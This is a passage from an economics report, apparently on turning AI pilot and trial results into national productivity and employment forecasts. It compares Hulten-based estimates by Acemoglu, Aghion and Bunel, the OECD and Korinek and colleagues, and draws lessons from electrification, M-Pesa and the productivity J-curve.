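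Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference. The national survey also shows that the Danish and American findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Danish data end in December 2024 and the national American evidence was weak over roughly the same period too.

The two studies also compare different things. The Danish one compares firms that encourage chatbots with firms that don't, and the American one compares occupations. They would respond differently to the same events:

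| What happens | Comparison of firms | Comparison of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people | Finds a fall | Finds a fall |
| All firms hire fewer young people for exposed jobs because they expect AI to improve | Finds nothing | Finds a fall |
| Demand for office work drops for reasons unrelated to AI | Finds nothing | Finds a fall and may blame AI |
| AI raises or lowers employment equally everywhere | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

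A fall in employment in exposed occupations that has no link to adopting firms fits both the second and third rows. The American fall is concentrated in jobs where AI does the task itself, which favours the second row, because a general slump in office work would not obviously follow that pattern. The effect of adjusting for education favours the third. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, and both explanations could be partly true.

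### From a gap to a number of jobs

Despite the 19% gap, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. Some of that growth may have come from young workers who left exposed jobs. If five out of 100 young people in exposed jobs move to a less exposed group that also started with 100, the groups end up with 95 and 105, a gap of about 10%, although nobody is out of work.

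The payroll figures give a rough upper limit on this one effect. Exposed occupations held 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022. If AI caused the whole gap and nobody found other work, employment in the age group would be about 12% lower than otherwise (0.57 × 21 points). This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment would be at most about 1.2% lower. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. However, the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, which tend to grow faster than average.

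Studies of adopting firms alone can't show how a technology affects employment across an industry. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing their employment. The French firms that bought robots also became more productive and kept hiring, but employment in their industries fell.

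AI's economy-wide effects are already large enough to matter for such comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found small and mixed effects on the labour market so far, with some effect on early-career workers. It also found that the boom in data centres had pushed up the prices of goods such as memory chips, and that AI had raised prices enough to increase headline inflation. If the central bank keeps interest rates higher as a result, firms will hire fewer people in every occupation, including those that never use AI. The building boom also creates jobs and incomes, and some of that money is spent far from any data centre. Comparing occupations or firms would miss whatever part of these effects they all share.

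## Adding task-level gains up to national productivity

Forecasters who need a national figure often start from single tasks rather than firms or occupations. They take the time that AI saves on each task in trials and add up the savings across the economy. The result is usually a forecast of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

### Hulten's theorem

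Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10%. The country can keep the same books with 0.2% of GDP left over, and the freed workers and computers can make something else. TFP rises by about 0.2%. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that the same arithmetic works for a whole economy:

> rise in TFP ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + s₃c₃ + …

Here s is a task's share of GDP, c is the percentage by which its cost falls, and the sum runs over every task.

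The forecaster doesn't need to know where the freed workers go, because the theorem assumes efficient markets, in which every worker earns what her work is worth. A bookkeeper on $30 an hour who moves to a $30 job at an insurer or a hotel adds as much value as before. This fails if she can't find a job, or if employers pay people less than their work is worth, as Indian landowners seem to have done before the reform of the rural employment scheme.

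The changes also have to be small, because s is based on spending before the technology arrived. If bookkeeping became almost free, it would no longer take up 2% of GDP, and making it even cheaper would be worth very little.

Adding up cost savings avoids one problem seen in the robot studies, because the sum counts the fall in a firm's costs but not the customers it takes from rivals.

### Acemoglu's forecast

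Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of Hulten's theorem to the next ten years of AI. He needed four numbers:

- 20% of GDP comes from tasks that AI could speed up considerably (exposed tasks).
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks.
- AI will cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks.

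Multiplying the four figures gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, so TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years than without AI. American TFP normally grows about 1% a year, so this gain equals about eight months of growth.

Only the 27% comes from studies of people working with AI. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, explain that Acemoglu averaged the 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment with short writing tasks and the 14% gain reported in an early version of the call-centre study. He left out a coding trial because its task was too narrow. The forecast for the whole American economy therefore has only one experiment and one company's call centre as direct evidence of AI's benefits.

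The call-centre study measured issues resolved per hour, while the writing study measured time per task. Resolving 14% more issues an hour means spending about 12% less time on each, so the average time saving is 26% rather than 27%, which hardly changes the forecast. The choice of studies matters more. The forecast would be 0.34% with the call-centre result alone and 0.98% with the writing result alone. If Acemoglu had also included the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial, the average saving would have been about 12% and the forecast 0.29%. None of these choices makes the forecast large, because the other inputs limit AI's effects to 4.6% of the economy.

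### Why Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times as large

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years. The table shows their inputs and how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when only one of his inputs is replaced with theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's forecast with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
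| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |

The MIT Stone Center's interactive online tool, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, gives the ratios between the two sets of inputs as 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07. Together they multiply to a gap of about ten. The first two account for a factor of about 6.5, and neither comes from a trial.

Acemoglu's 20% matches a study that rated thousands of work tasks by whether a language model could make them much faster. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the human abilities that work requires, which is a looser test, so more work passes it. They note that the 60% isn't a share of GDP, but they assume that the share of GDP would be similar.

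Both figures for profitability come from one study of computer vision (software that interprets images). At the prices of the time, AI was worth using on 23% of the vision tasks it could do. That share would reach about 50% in ten years if the cost of AI fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if it halved every year. Prices have moved the way Aghion and Bunel assumed. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make language models three times as efficient each year. A forecast that holds the cost of AI constant for a decade therefore looks too low, although image recognition is a questionable basis for predicting how many firms will use chatbots.

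The 40% saving is the average of three studies. Aghion and Bunel added the coding trial, in which programmers finished a set task about 56% faster. For the call centre, they replaced the 14% gain with 25%, roughly the gain after agents had used the assistant for a few months. Using the later figure is reasonable for a ten-year forecast.

The weak point is combining a high exposed share with a high average saving. Ratings that put 60% of the economy as exposed include tasks that suit AI less well than writing press releases and computer code, so the average saving should probably fall as the exposed share rises. If AI saves 40% on the 20% of GDP that both forecasts count as exposed, and only 10% on the 40% that only Aghion and Bunel count, their forecast falls by half to 3.4% with their other inputs unchanged.

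Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with their estimate of 6.8% over ten years near the middle. They also made a forecast that uses no trials and assumes that AI will matter as much as earlier technologies did. European labour productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster during the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War, and American productivity grew 0.8 points a year faster during the computer boom around 2000 than in the decade before. This method avoids the problem of adding up tasks, but whether AI will matter as much as electricity did is much of what the forecaster wants to find out.

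### Industries and the speed of adoption

A saving in one industry also helps its customers. If AI makes legal work and accounts cheaper, a builder who buys both can put up houses for less without using AI. The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) models industries as buying from one another, and forecasts that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. A later version puts the TFP figure at 0.3 to 0.9 points.

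Some forecasts predict labour productivity and others predict TFP, so their figures are not directly comparable. Labour productivity rises more than TFP because firms that can produce more cheaply also invest in more equipment. Once that investment is complete, the gain in labour productivity is roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain would then mean a labour productivity gain of about 1.2%.

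The OECD's update for the G7 countries, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), averages the three most precise trial estimates to get a gain of 30%. This is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but he counts the gain as a saving on labour only. The OECD economists count it as a saving on all costs, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees her desk and computer sooner. This choice nearly doubles the forecast, and trials of writing speed cannot show whether it is right.

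They assumed that AI would spread as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at an intermediate pace like that of computers and the internet. Under these assumptions, 30% to 60% of American firms would be using AI in their core business by 2034. AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, which have fewer banks, software firms and consultancies for their size and are adopting AI more slowly. The forecasts therefore differ considerably between countries, although the main trial input is the same.

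### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute at Anthropic, uses different inputs to describe three possible economies at the start of 2030, and gives no probabilities for them. Total factor productivity is 0.7% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 3.1% higher in the substantial one and 13.4% higher in the extreme one.

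| Forecast | Share of tasks done with AI | Cost saving on those tasks | Addition to TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% (labour only) | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% | 40% (labour only) | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% | 36% | 0.51 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% | 55% | 2.10 |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. In Aghion and Bunel's estimate, AI does as large a share of tasks as in the extreme scenario, but it saves less on each task and takes four more years to reach that share.

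Korinek and colleagues separate evidence from judgement by stating where each number comes from. They measured the starting point in mid-2026. Records of how people use Claude suggested that AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks. From surveys of firms, they judged that people used AI about 10% of the times they did those tasks. Field trials and studies of leading firms gave a cost saving per use of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 26% to 36%. The 2030 values for all three inputs are assumptions. In the extreme scenario, the saving grows enough to more than double productivity on each task, well beyond what the trials found.

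Better trials of the usual kind would therefore narrow the range of these forecasts less than one might hope, because the forecasts differ most in how much work AI will do. A more useful trial would pick tasks at random from all those in an occupation, including the dull and awkward ones, and measure how many AI speeds up. Its results could replace the exposure ratings, which are based on people's opinions.

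*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

Predicting GDP and wages from a productivity gain takes further assumptions. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher than without AI although TFP is only 3.1% higher, mostly because firms invest in more capital, such as data centres, and use it to do work that people did before. How much capital the world's investors would supply in a national boom is uncertain, and an office pilot cannot measure it. Korinek and colleagues tried a range of values in the extreme scenario, and the rise in GDP varied from 21% to 43%. The average wage ranged from 9% lower than without AI to 30% higher.

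### Tasks that hold back the rest

Suppose writing a report takes an hour of research and an hour of checking. If AI does the research in 10% less time, the job takes 114 minutes instead of 120, and output per hour rises by 5.3%, close to the 5.4% that Hulten's formula gives. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the job still takes 66 minutes, so output per hour is 1.8 times as high. The formula predicts √10, or about 3.2, times as high, because it keeps the weight on research at one half however little time research takes.

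Economists use the term "weak link" for a task, such as checking, that limits the output of the whole process. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people do more of a task when it gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so if a task becomes 1% cheaper, people do only about 0.5% more of it. Spending on the task therefore falls, and further savings on it add less to overall productivity.

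The effect on their own results is small. For the extreme scenario, the simple formula gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%. The effect becomes large when AI makes tasks far cheaper. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the tasks that people used to do. Labour is 60% of all costs, so those tasks made up 18%. The table keeps that 18% fixed and shows how much TFP would rise as AI makes those tasks cheaper, under three assumptions.

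| Cost of the tasks falls to | Hulten's formula | Elasticity of 0.5 | Tasks always needed in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| 1/10 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 129% | 42% | 22% |

The formula is a reasonable guide at the savings that trials have typically found. At a hundredfold saving it is useless, because the gain then depends mainly on how much work AI still can't do. Even if the tasks AI can do became free, TFP could rise by no more than 49% with an elasticity of 0.5, or 22% with fixed proportions. A forecaster who expects very capable AI should therefore worry less about whether a pilot's speed-up was tenfold or fiftyfold and more about which tasks the pilot left out.

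Bottlenecks can also move. The software company that doubled its output got past its shortage of human reviewers by automating many of the reviews. The elasticity is uncertain, with published estimates ranging from below one to above one. If it is above one, people spend more on the tasks that get cheaper, and Hulten's formula underestimates the productivity gain.

A related objection is that firms may save little when a machine first takes over a task. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who studied past automation, point out that if machines improve gradually, firms will switch as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker. The switch then saves nothing, and the gains come later, as the machine gets cheaper. Trials of chatbots measured large savings straight away, perhaps because the technology arrived suddenly, before firms had time to switch. But these savings may not be typical of the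 next tasks that AI takes over, so a forecast that applies 27% to all of them could be too high in the early years.

### Time that never becomes output

The formula counts every hour that AI saves as an hour spent producing something else. If firms turn only half of the saved time into output, a forecaster should halve the 27%, which lowers Acemoglu's 0.66% to 0.33%. None of the four forecasts has a separate input for saved time that doesn't become output, although trials that measure a job's total output already account for some of it.

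Job losses are a more serious problem for Hulten's theorem, which does not account for unemployment. Korinek and colleagues model a labour market in which displaced office workers have to find work in other occupations. Unemployment in 2030 is 3.9% in their modest scenario, 4.6% in the substantial one and 11.9% in the extreme one. An economy with 12% unemployment would be producing less than its technology allows.

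### New products

Adding up the gains on today's tasks, such as cheaper bookkeeping, leaves out the value of new products and services. Much of the benefit of earlier technologies came from things that nobody could buy before.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American firms, whose executives reported that the gains from AI came mainly from innovation and better ways of reaching customers, and less from cutting costs. If they are right, forecasts based only on cost savings miss the larger part of the gains. Forecasters can't just add up the executives' figures, though, because a firm that uses AI to write better advertisements may be taking sales from a competitor. In that case the country gains little, as with the French factories that bought robots.

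*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the evidence, describes an attempt to value new products. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. They estimated that the larger choice could still eventually raise the benefit readers get from books, beyond what they pay, by 25% to 50%. Little of that gain would show up as a cost saving in a trial of a writing assistant.

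Some new work adds less to productivity. Danish teachers who spend time spotting homework written by AI are doing a new task, but it only repairs damage that AI caused. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, new tasks affect how income is divided between workers and owners of capital but add nothing directly to TFP. All the forecasts are probably too low because they don't fully count the gains from new tasks, and nobody has a good estimate of the shortfall.

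### AI that speeds up research

Lowering the cost of a task raises output once, whereas faster research can keep raising it for decades. Aghion and Bunel leave out the effect of faster research, so they say their forecast may be a lower bound. They also say growth could be lower because a few large companies control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep new firms out.

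Korinek and colleagues do include research, but find that it matters little by 2030. In their model, the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research in any given year, so AI increases research spending by raising GDP. If GDP is 5% higher, research spending is 5% higher too, and TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Ideas also get harder to find, so a lasting 10% increase in research raises the stock of ideas by only about 3.5%, over decades. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock is just 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

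Those results depend on how AI enters the model. The model assumes that research improves only in step with the rest of the economy, held back by physical work such as experiments. It doesn't let better AI speed up the development of the next AI, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound. If AI directly doubled the amount of research, their formula would make the stock of ideas about 27% larger in the long run. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools are already speeding up research and development. Omitting this speedup could change a forecast for 2040 far more than one for 2030, and trials of office tasks provide no evidence about it.

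### AI in the national statistics

A forecaster can check these sums against recent productivity growth. American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s (Syverson, 2026). If that difference lasted ten years, it would make GDP per head about 7% higher. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the faster growth.

Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects. Syverson also doubts that AI alone started the pickup, because investment in AI was tiny at the time. The pandemic surge in new businesses and job changes fits the dates better. But he says AI could be contributing by now.

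Imas, by contrast, reviewed evidence up to March 2026 and took a large upward revision of the official data as a sign of gains from AI. Imas also noted that the economist Jason Furman had come to agree with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers behind the call-centre study, that the figures reflected AI. By Furman's count, productivity had grown by 2.8% over the latest year and stood 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, just before the pandemic. The 2.2% could include the effects of anything that has changed since then, which limits how much the comparison can prove about AI.

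Comparing industries should help, since some use far more AI than others. Syverson found that productivity growth had generally sped up more in industries that use more AI, but the link was weak enough to be chance. Retail weakens the link because its productivity rose a lot with little AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but he warns that dropping an awkward data point is risky. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also found faster growth in industries that use more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the pickup in national productivity growth, and AI use explained little of it.

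The formula suggests why the data are hard to interpret. With the inputs that Korinek and colleagues measured for mid-2026, it gives 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30, or about 0.25%, for the total rise in TFP from AI so far. With the highest saving they consider, it gives 0.38%. These figures correspond to a rise in labour productivity of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. The pickup that Syverson describes totals nearly 3% over four years, so on these inputs AI explains less than a quarter of the pickup.

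Other estimates are higher. Fortune (2026) reports a calculation by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% by late 2024, compared with 2022. Total productivity grew by about 4% in those two years, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the growth, though the magazine calls its contribution modest. AI would also have produced in two years nearly all the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten.

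National data up to mid-2026 can't yet show which forecast is closest. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from the same point in 2026, and nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027. By 2030 GDP is growing at 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. The first rate could look like an ordinary year, but the other two exceed the 4.7% growth of the American economy in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

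## Allowing for years of change after the pilot ends

Office trials of AI tools have mostly lasted a few months, but forecasts built on them run to 2030 or 2035. Over those years the technology gets better and cheaper, users reorganise their work around it, and people find uses that nobody had in mind during the trial. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, defines a general-purpose technology in nearly the same way, as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Such a technology can keep raising productivity growth, while an ordinary invention raises it only until everyone has it.

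It is too early to know how these changes will turn out for AI. Electricity and mobile money are old enough that researchers can compare the early results with what happened later.

### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors were driving factory machinery by about 1883. In 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

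A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked these factories on many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to a History News Network account of the economic historian Paul David's work. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

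Many factory owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn their old shafts, which changed little. The big gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine, because a factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online explainer of David's research, puts electricity's share of factory drive at 3% in 1899. That share took roughly two decades to pass 50%, and the effect on productivity came in the early 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

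Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer ran a trial in 1895 in a factory where power made up 5% of costs. An electric motor replaces the steam engine and cuts the power bill by a fifth, so total costs fall by 1%. Thirty years later the owner puts up a new building with a motor on each machine, and all other costs fall by a fifth too, which saves another 19% of the original costs. The trial measured the first saving correctly but missed 95% of the eventual benefit. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, argues that in real factories electric drive saved energy, but the greater output from the same capital and labour mattered more.

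A longer trial in the same building would not have helped much. The owner would have needed to build a different factory, at a time when few people knew how to design one and abandoning a sound steam-era building was expensive. Motors and power supplies also improved over the same decades, so reorganisation can't account for all of the delay.

### Electricity on American farms

In 1923 a group that included the local power company, the state university and makers of electrical equipment began a pilot of farm electrification near Red Wing, Minnesota. The group built a six-mile power line to learn whether farmers could use electricity profitably. Manufacturers lent the farms appliances and machines free for three years, but the farms paid for their power, at rates meant to cover the cost of serving three customers per mile of line (Lewis and Severnini 2016, *The Value of Rural Electricity*).

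The planners expected an average farm to use 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month. By 1927 eight of the farms averaged 307. About 70% of the electricity went to household appliances, lighting and water pumping, and the rest to farm machines. Many people considered the project a success, and its findings helped bring about the federal agency that lent money for rural power lines from 1935.

In 1934 the University of Minnesota went back to see what farmers did once they were responsible for the equipment themselves. Its report, *The Trend in the Use of Electricity on the Farm* (1934), shows that average use on six of the farms fell from about 280 kWh a month in 1927 to 170 in 1930 and 111 in 1934. The 1934 figure was lower than in 1924 and little more than half of the planners' original forecast.

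Much of the fall came from cooking. An electric cooker used 100 to 200 kWh a month, and four of the seven households that had one went back to burning wood, which most of them could cut on their own land. Some farmers gave up electric incubators because commercial hatcheries sold chicks more cheaply. They stopped using the largest motors because much of the threshing took place too far from the power line. The Depression probably reduced use as well, though the university doesn't mention it. But nobody gave up electricity altogether, and refrigerators, washing machines, water pumps and cream separators remained popular.

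The pilot therefore gave good evidence that farmers wanted electricity, mainly at home. It overestimated how much they would buy, because the equipment was free and the university was supervising. The early results from the factories were far too low, whereas in the farm pilot, measured use fell by more than half within seven years.

The pilot could not show what electricity would do to the countryside over several decades. Fewer than one in ten American farms had power in 1930 and nearly all had it by 1960, when farmers were using more than 100 kinds of electric machine. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) compares counties that came within reach of a large power plant at different times. Companies chose sites based on construction costs and demand from cities, and rural customers used less than 10% of the plants' output, so the timing probably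 had little to do with how the nearby farms were doing.

In the short run, electricity raised the value of farmland and houses and increased farm employment, but had little effect on local incomes or on other industries. By 2000, the counties that got power early had 15% more people than similar counties that got it late, and the extra jobs were mostly in construction, services and trade. Spread over 70 years, the population difference is about 0.2% a year, too small for any pilot to detect.

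The missing intercept makes this long-run figure hard to apply to the whole country, because some of the extra people may have moved from the late counties. The short-run results also depend on the method. In their 2016 draft, Lewis and Severnini found that electrification shrank nearby towns, and they valued an electrified home at 32% of a rural family's annual income. In the later version, they found no effect on other industries and valued access at 24%. In both versions, the benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even where farms were far apart, which supports the conclusion people drew from Red Wing.

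### Grid connections in Kenya and Rwanda

A much better-designed trial of rural electricity found far less benefit. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) offered randomly chosen groups of households in 150 Kenyan communities a cheaper connection to the grid. Cutting the usual $398 price by 57% raised the share of households that connected by less than 25 percentage points. Those that connected used very little power, and Lee and colleagues estimated that the connections were worth only about a fifth of what they cost to build. Roughly 16 and 32 months after connection, they found no meaningful effects on a wide range of outcomes, including health, political knowledge and children's test scores.

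Lee and colleagues say the effects may take longer to appear. They also note that poor households may have wanted a connection but been unable to raise the money, and that the power supply was unreliable.

The Red Wing farms in Minnesota got power lines and many free appliances, while the Kenyan households got only a connection. American households could also later borrow cheaply for wiring and appliances through federal schemes. In a later article, *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) conclude that household access isn't enough on its own, and that programmes may work better if they also help people do more with the power.

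Time alone does not seem to fix weak early results in rural electrification. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, followed 41 communities that had joined the grid up to ten years earlier. Nearly half of the households were still unconnected. Electricity use and appliance ownership were low and had not increased. A forecaster who had dismissed the weak early results as a slow start would still have been wrong up to ten years later. These findings don't show what would happen if the same households could afford a pump or a refrigerator.

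### What customers did with M-Pesa

M-Pesa is a Kenyan service that lets people hold and send money by mobile phone, and deposit and withdraw cash at local shops. Its pilot began in 2005, when the phone company Safaricom and its part-owner Vodafone tried it with a few hundred customers of a microlender, who were supposed to use it to repay their loans.

Nick Hughes and Susie Lonie, who led the project, wrote in 2007 that people soon found other uses. Some paid money in before a journey and took it out at the other end, which was safer than carrying cash. Some used it to keep money safe overnight, and small businesses used it to pay each other. Safaricom changed its plans and launched M-Pesa nationally in 2007 as a way to "send money home".

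The M-Pesa pilot showed that customers could use the technology and that shopkeepers could handle the cash. A careful randomised trial of its original purpose would have measured whether borrowers repaid on time, which had little to do with M-Pesa's later importance. A pilot with a few hundred users also can't show how valuable a payment network will become, since sending money is useful only if the recipient can collect it.

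In a 2016 paper in *Science*, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated the wider effect by comparing Kenyan households according to how much the number of M-Pesa agents near them had grown. They concluded that access had lifted about 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. The gains were larger in households headed by women, some of whom moved from farming into business. This is weaker evidence than a trial would give. Agents may have opened where incomes were about to rise anyway, and new traders may have taken customers from old ones.

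Hughes and Lonie learned more from watching what customers did than they could have from the repayment rate. An organization piloting an AI tool can easily do the same by recording every use employees make of it, including unintended ones. Surprises of this kind have already happened with AI. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as a follow-on invention because it gave people a conversational interface to language models they had previously reached through code or a specialist website.

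### The productivity J-curve

National statistics mostly fail to count what the work of reorganising produces. If a firm pays ten employees to put up an office, the statistics record a new building as output, but if it pays them to redesign its processes around AI, the statistics record their wages and hours and no output. Economists call the result of such work intangible capital. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern the "productivity J-curve".

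Syverson describes two opposite errors in measuring productivity. Early on, firms put a lot of effort into intangible capital, such as new processes, that the statistics don't record, so measured output is too low and productivity seems to dip. Later those processes help make goods but are missing from measured inputs, so productivity looks better than it is.

An economy with 100 units of labour and ordinary capital shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and productivity starts at 100.

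| Stage | Goods and services sold | Value of new reorganisation work | Contribution of past reorganisation, as an input | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy reorganisation | 93 | 10 | 0 | 93 | 103 |
| Partly finished | 103 | 5 | 3 | 103 | 105 |
| Finished | 118 | 2 | 10 | 118 | 109 |

Measured productivity is the goods sold divided by 100 inputs. True productivity also counts reorganisation work as output and the contribution of past reorganisation as an input, so in the last row it is 120 ÷ 110. It rises by 9% over the whole period. An economist with data only from the second stage would conclude that the technology had reduced productivity by 7%. One who looked only at the change between the last two stages would conclude that productivity had grown by nearly 15%, when it had really grown by 4%.

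Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade, and the total error could reach double-digit percentages. He infers that slow measured growth while AI is widely used doesn't show that AI has no effect.

### Telling a delay from a failure

That inference is correct, but anyone promoting a useless technology could make it too. Slow growth can be compatible with success without being evidence of it. People usually cite technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the dynamo and the computer. Household electricity in Rwanda is a less encouraging comparison.

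*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) summarises a different objection from the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who thinks the J-curve leaves out institutions such as regulation, academic incentives and competition. On this view, gains that arrive late can also be temporary. Personal computers spread from the late 1970s, and American productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, but the surge then faded and other countries largely missed it.

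Several kinds of evidence, including the amount of hidden investment, would help to distinguish a delay from a failure well before the productivity figures are conclusive. If firms' intangible work, such as retraining staff and redesigning processes, is making measured productivity 2% too low, that work must be worth about 2% of output, or some $600 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Surveys of the hours firms spend on this work could show whether they are investing roughly that much. Spending on data centres doesn't count towards the total, because the statistics already include it.

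Forecasters can also learn from whether the earliest adopters use a technology more over time. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery rose for decades before the productivity gains arrived. Electricity use fell on the Red Wing farms and stayed flat in Rwanda. If a firm's staff use an AI tool less in the second year than in the first, a forecaster should not assume that the benefits will come later.

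The best evidence would come from comparing firms that have reorganised with firms that have only bought the technology. If the gains are only delayed, some firms should already have them. Chen and Stratton found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that reviews of their code took longer and more of the changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. The software company that doubled its output automated many of its reviews, which suggests that other firms could overcome this obstacle too, although few have such a determined boss or an unlimited AI budget.

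Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain a weak result should say in advance how large the gain will be and when it will come. Without a date, no result could count against the explanation.

### Results that go out of date

All of this applies to AI trials, with the added difficulty that AI improves much faster than electric motors did. The economist Daniel Björkegren argued in *Nature* in 2026 that trial results go out of date quickly and miss wider changes. METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed changed from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in under a year.

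Part of the improvement comes from falling costs. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that, up to 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. They also compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 chip from 2024 that did about 50 times as much computing, so the price per unit of computing fell almost sixty-fold in 17 years. A pilot's finding that a tool costs too much for some job may therefore become outdated before its other findings do.

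Findings about laws and workplaces should last longer than findings about a model's speed. If a trial finds that a lawyer must still read every contract before signing it, or that employees go home early when nobody asks for more output, a better model won't necessarily change that. The time a model takes to draft a report, however, is a poor guide to next year's model. A forecaster can keep the legal and workplace findings from an old trial and replace its estimate of the speed-up with a newer one.

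Researchers can also repeat the same trial with each new model, as METR's fixed research task allows. Red Wing is still useful a century later because the university metered the equipment and returned to the same farms.

### Capability thresholds

Forecasters can extend the trend from repeated trials. If three yearly studies of an industry found that AI had no effect on employment, for example, a forecaster would naturally predict no effect in the fourth year.

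Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model in which that prediction can fail completely. They distinguish two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and more of it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can grow before misunderstandings, meetings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. In their worked example, the most productive size of firm is:

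> best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

Most people in the example have a coordination score of 0.75, which makes six the best size. The table shows the results as coordination rises, next to a straight line drawn through the results at 0.75 and 0.85.

| Coordination | Best size of firm | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
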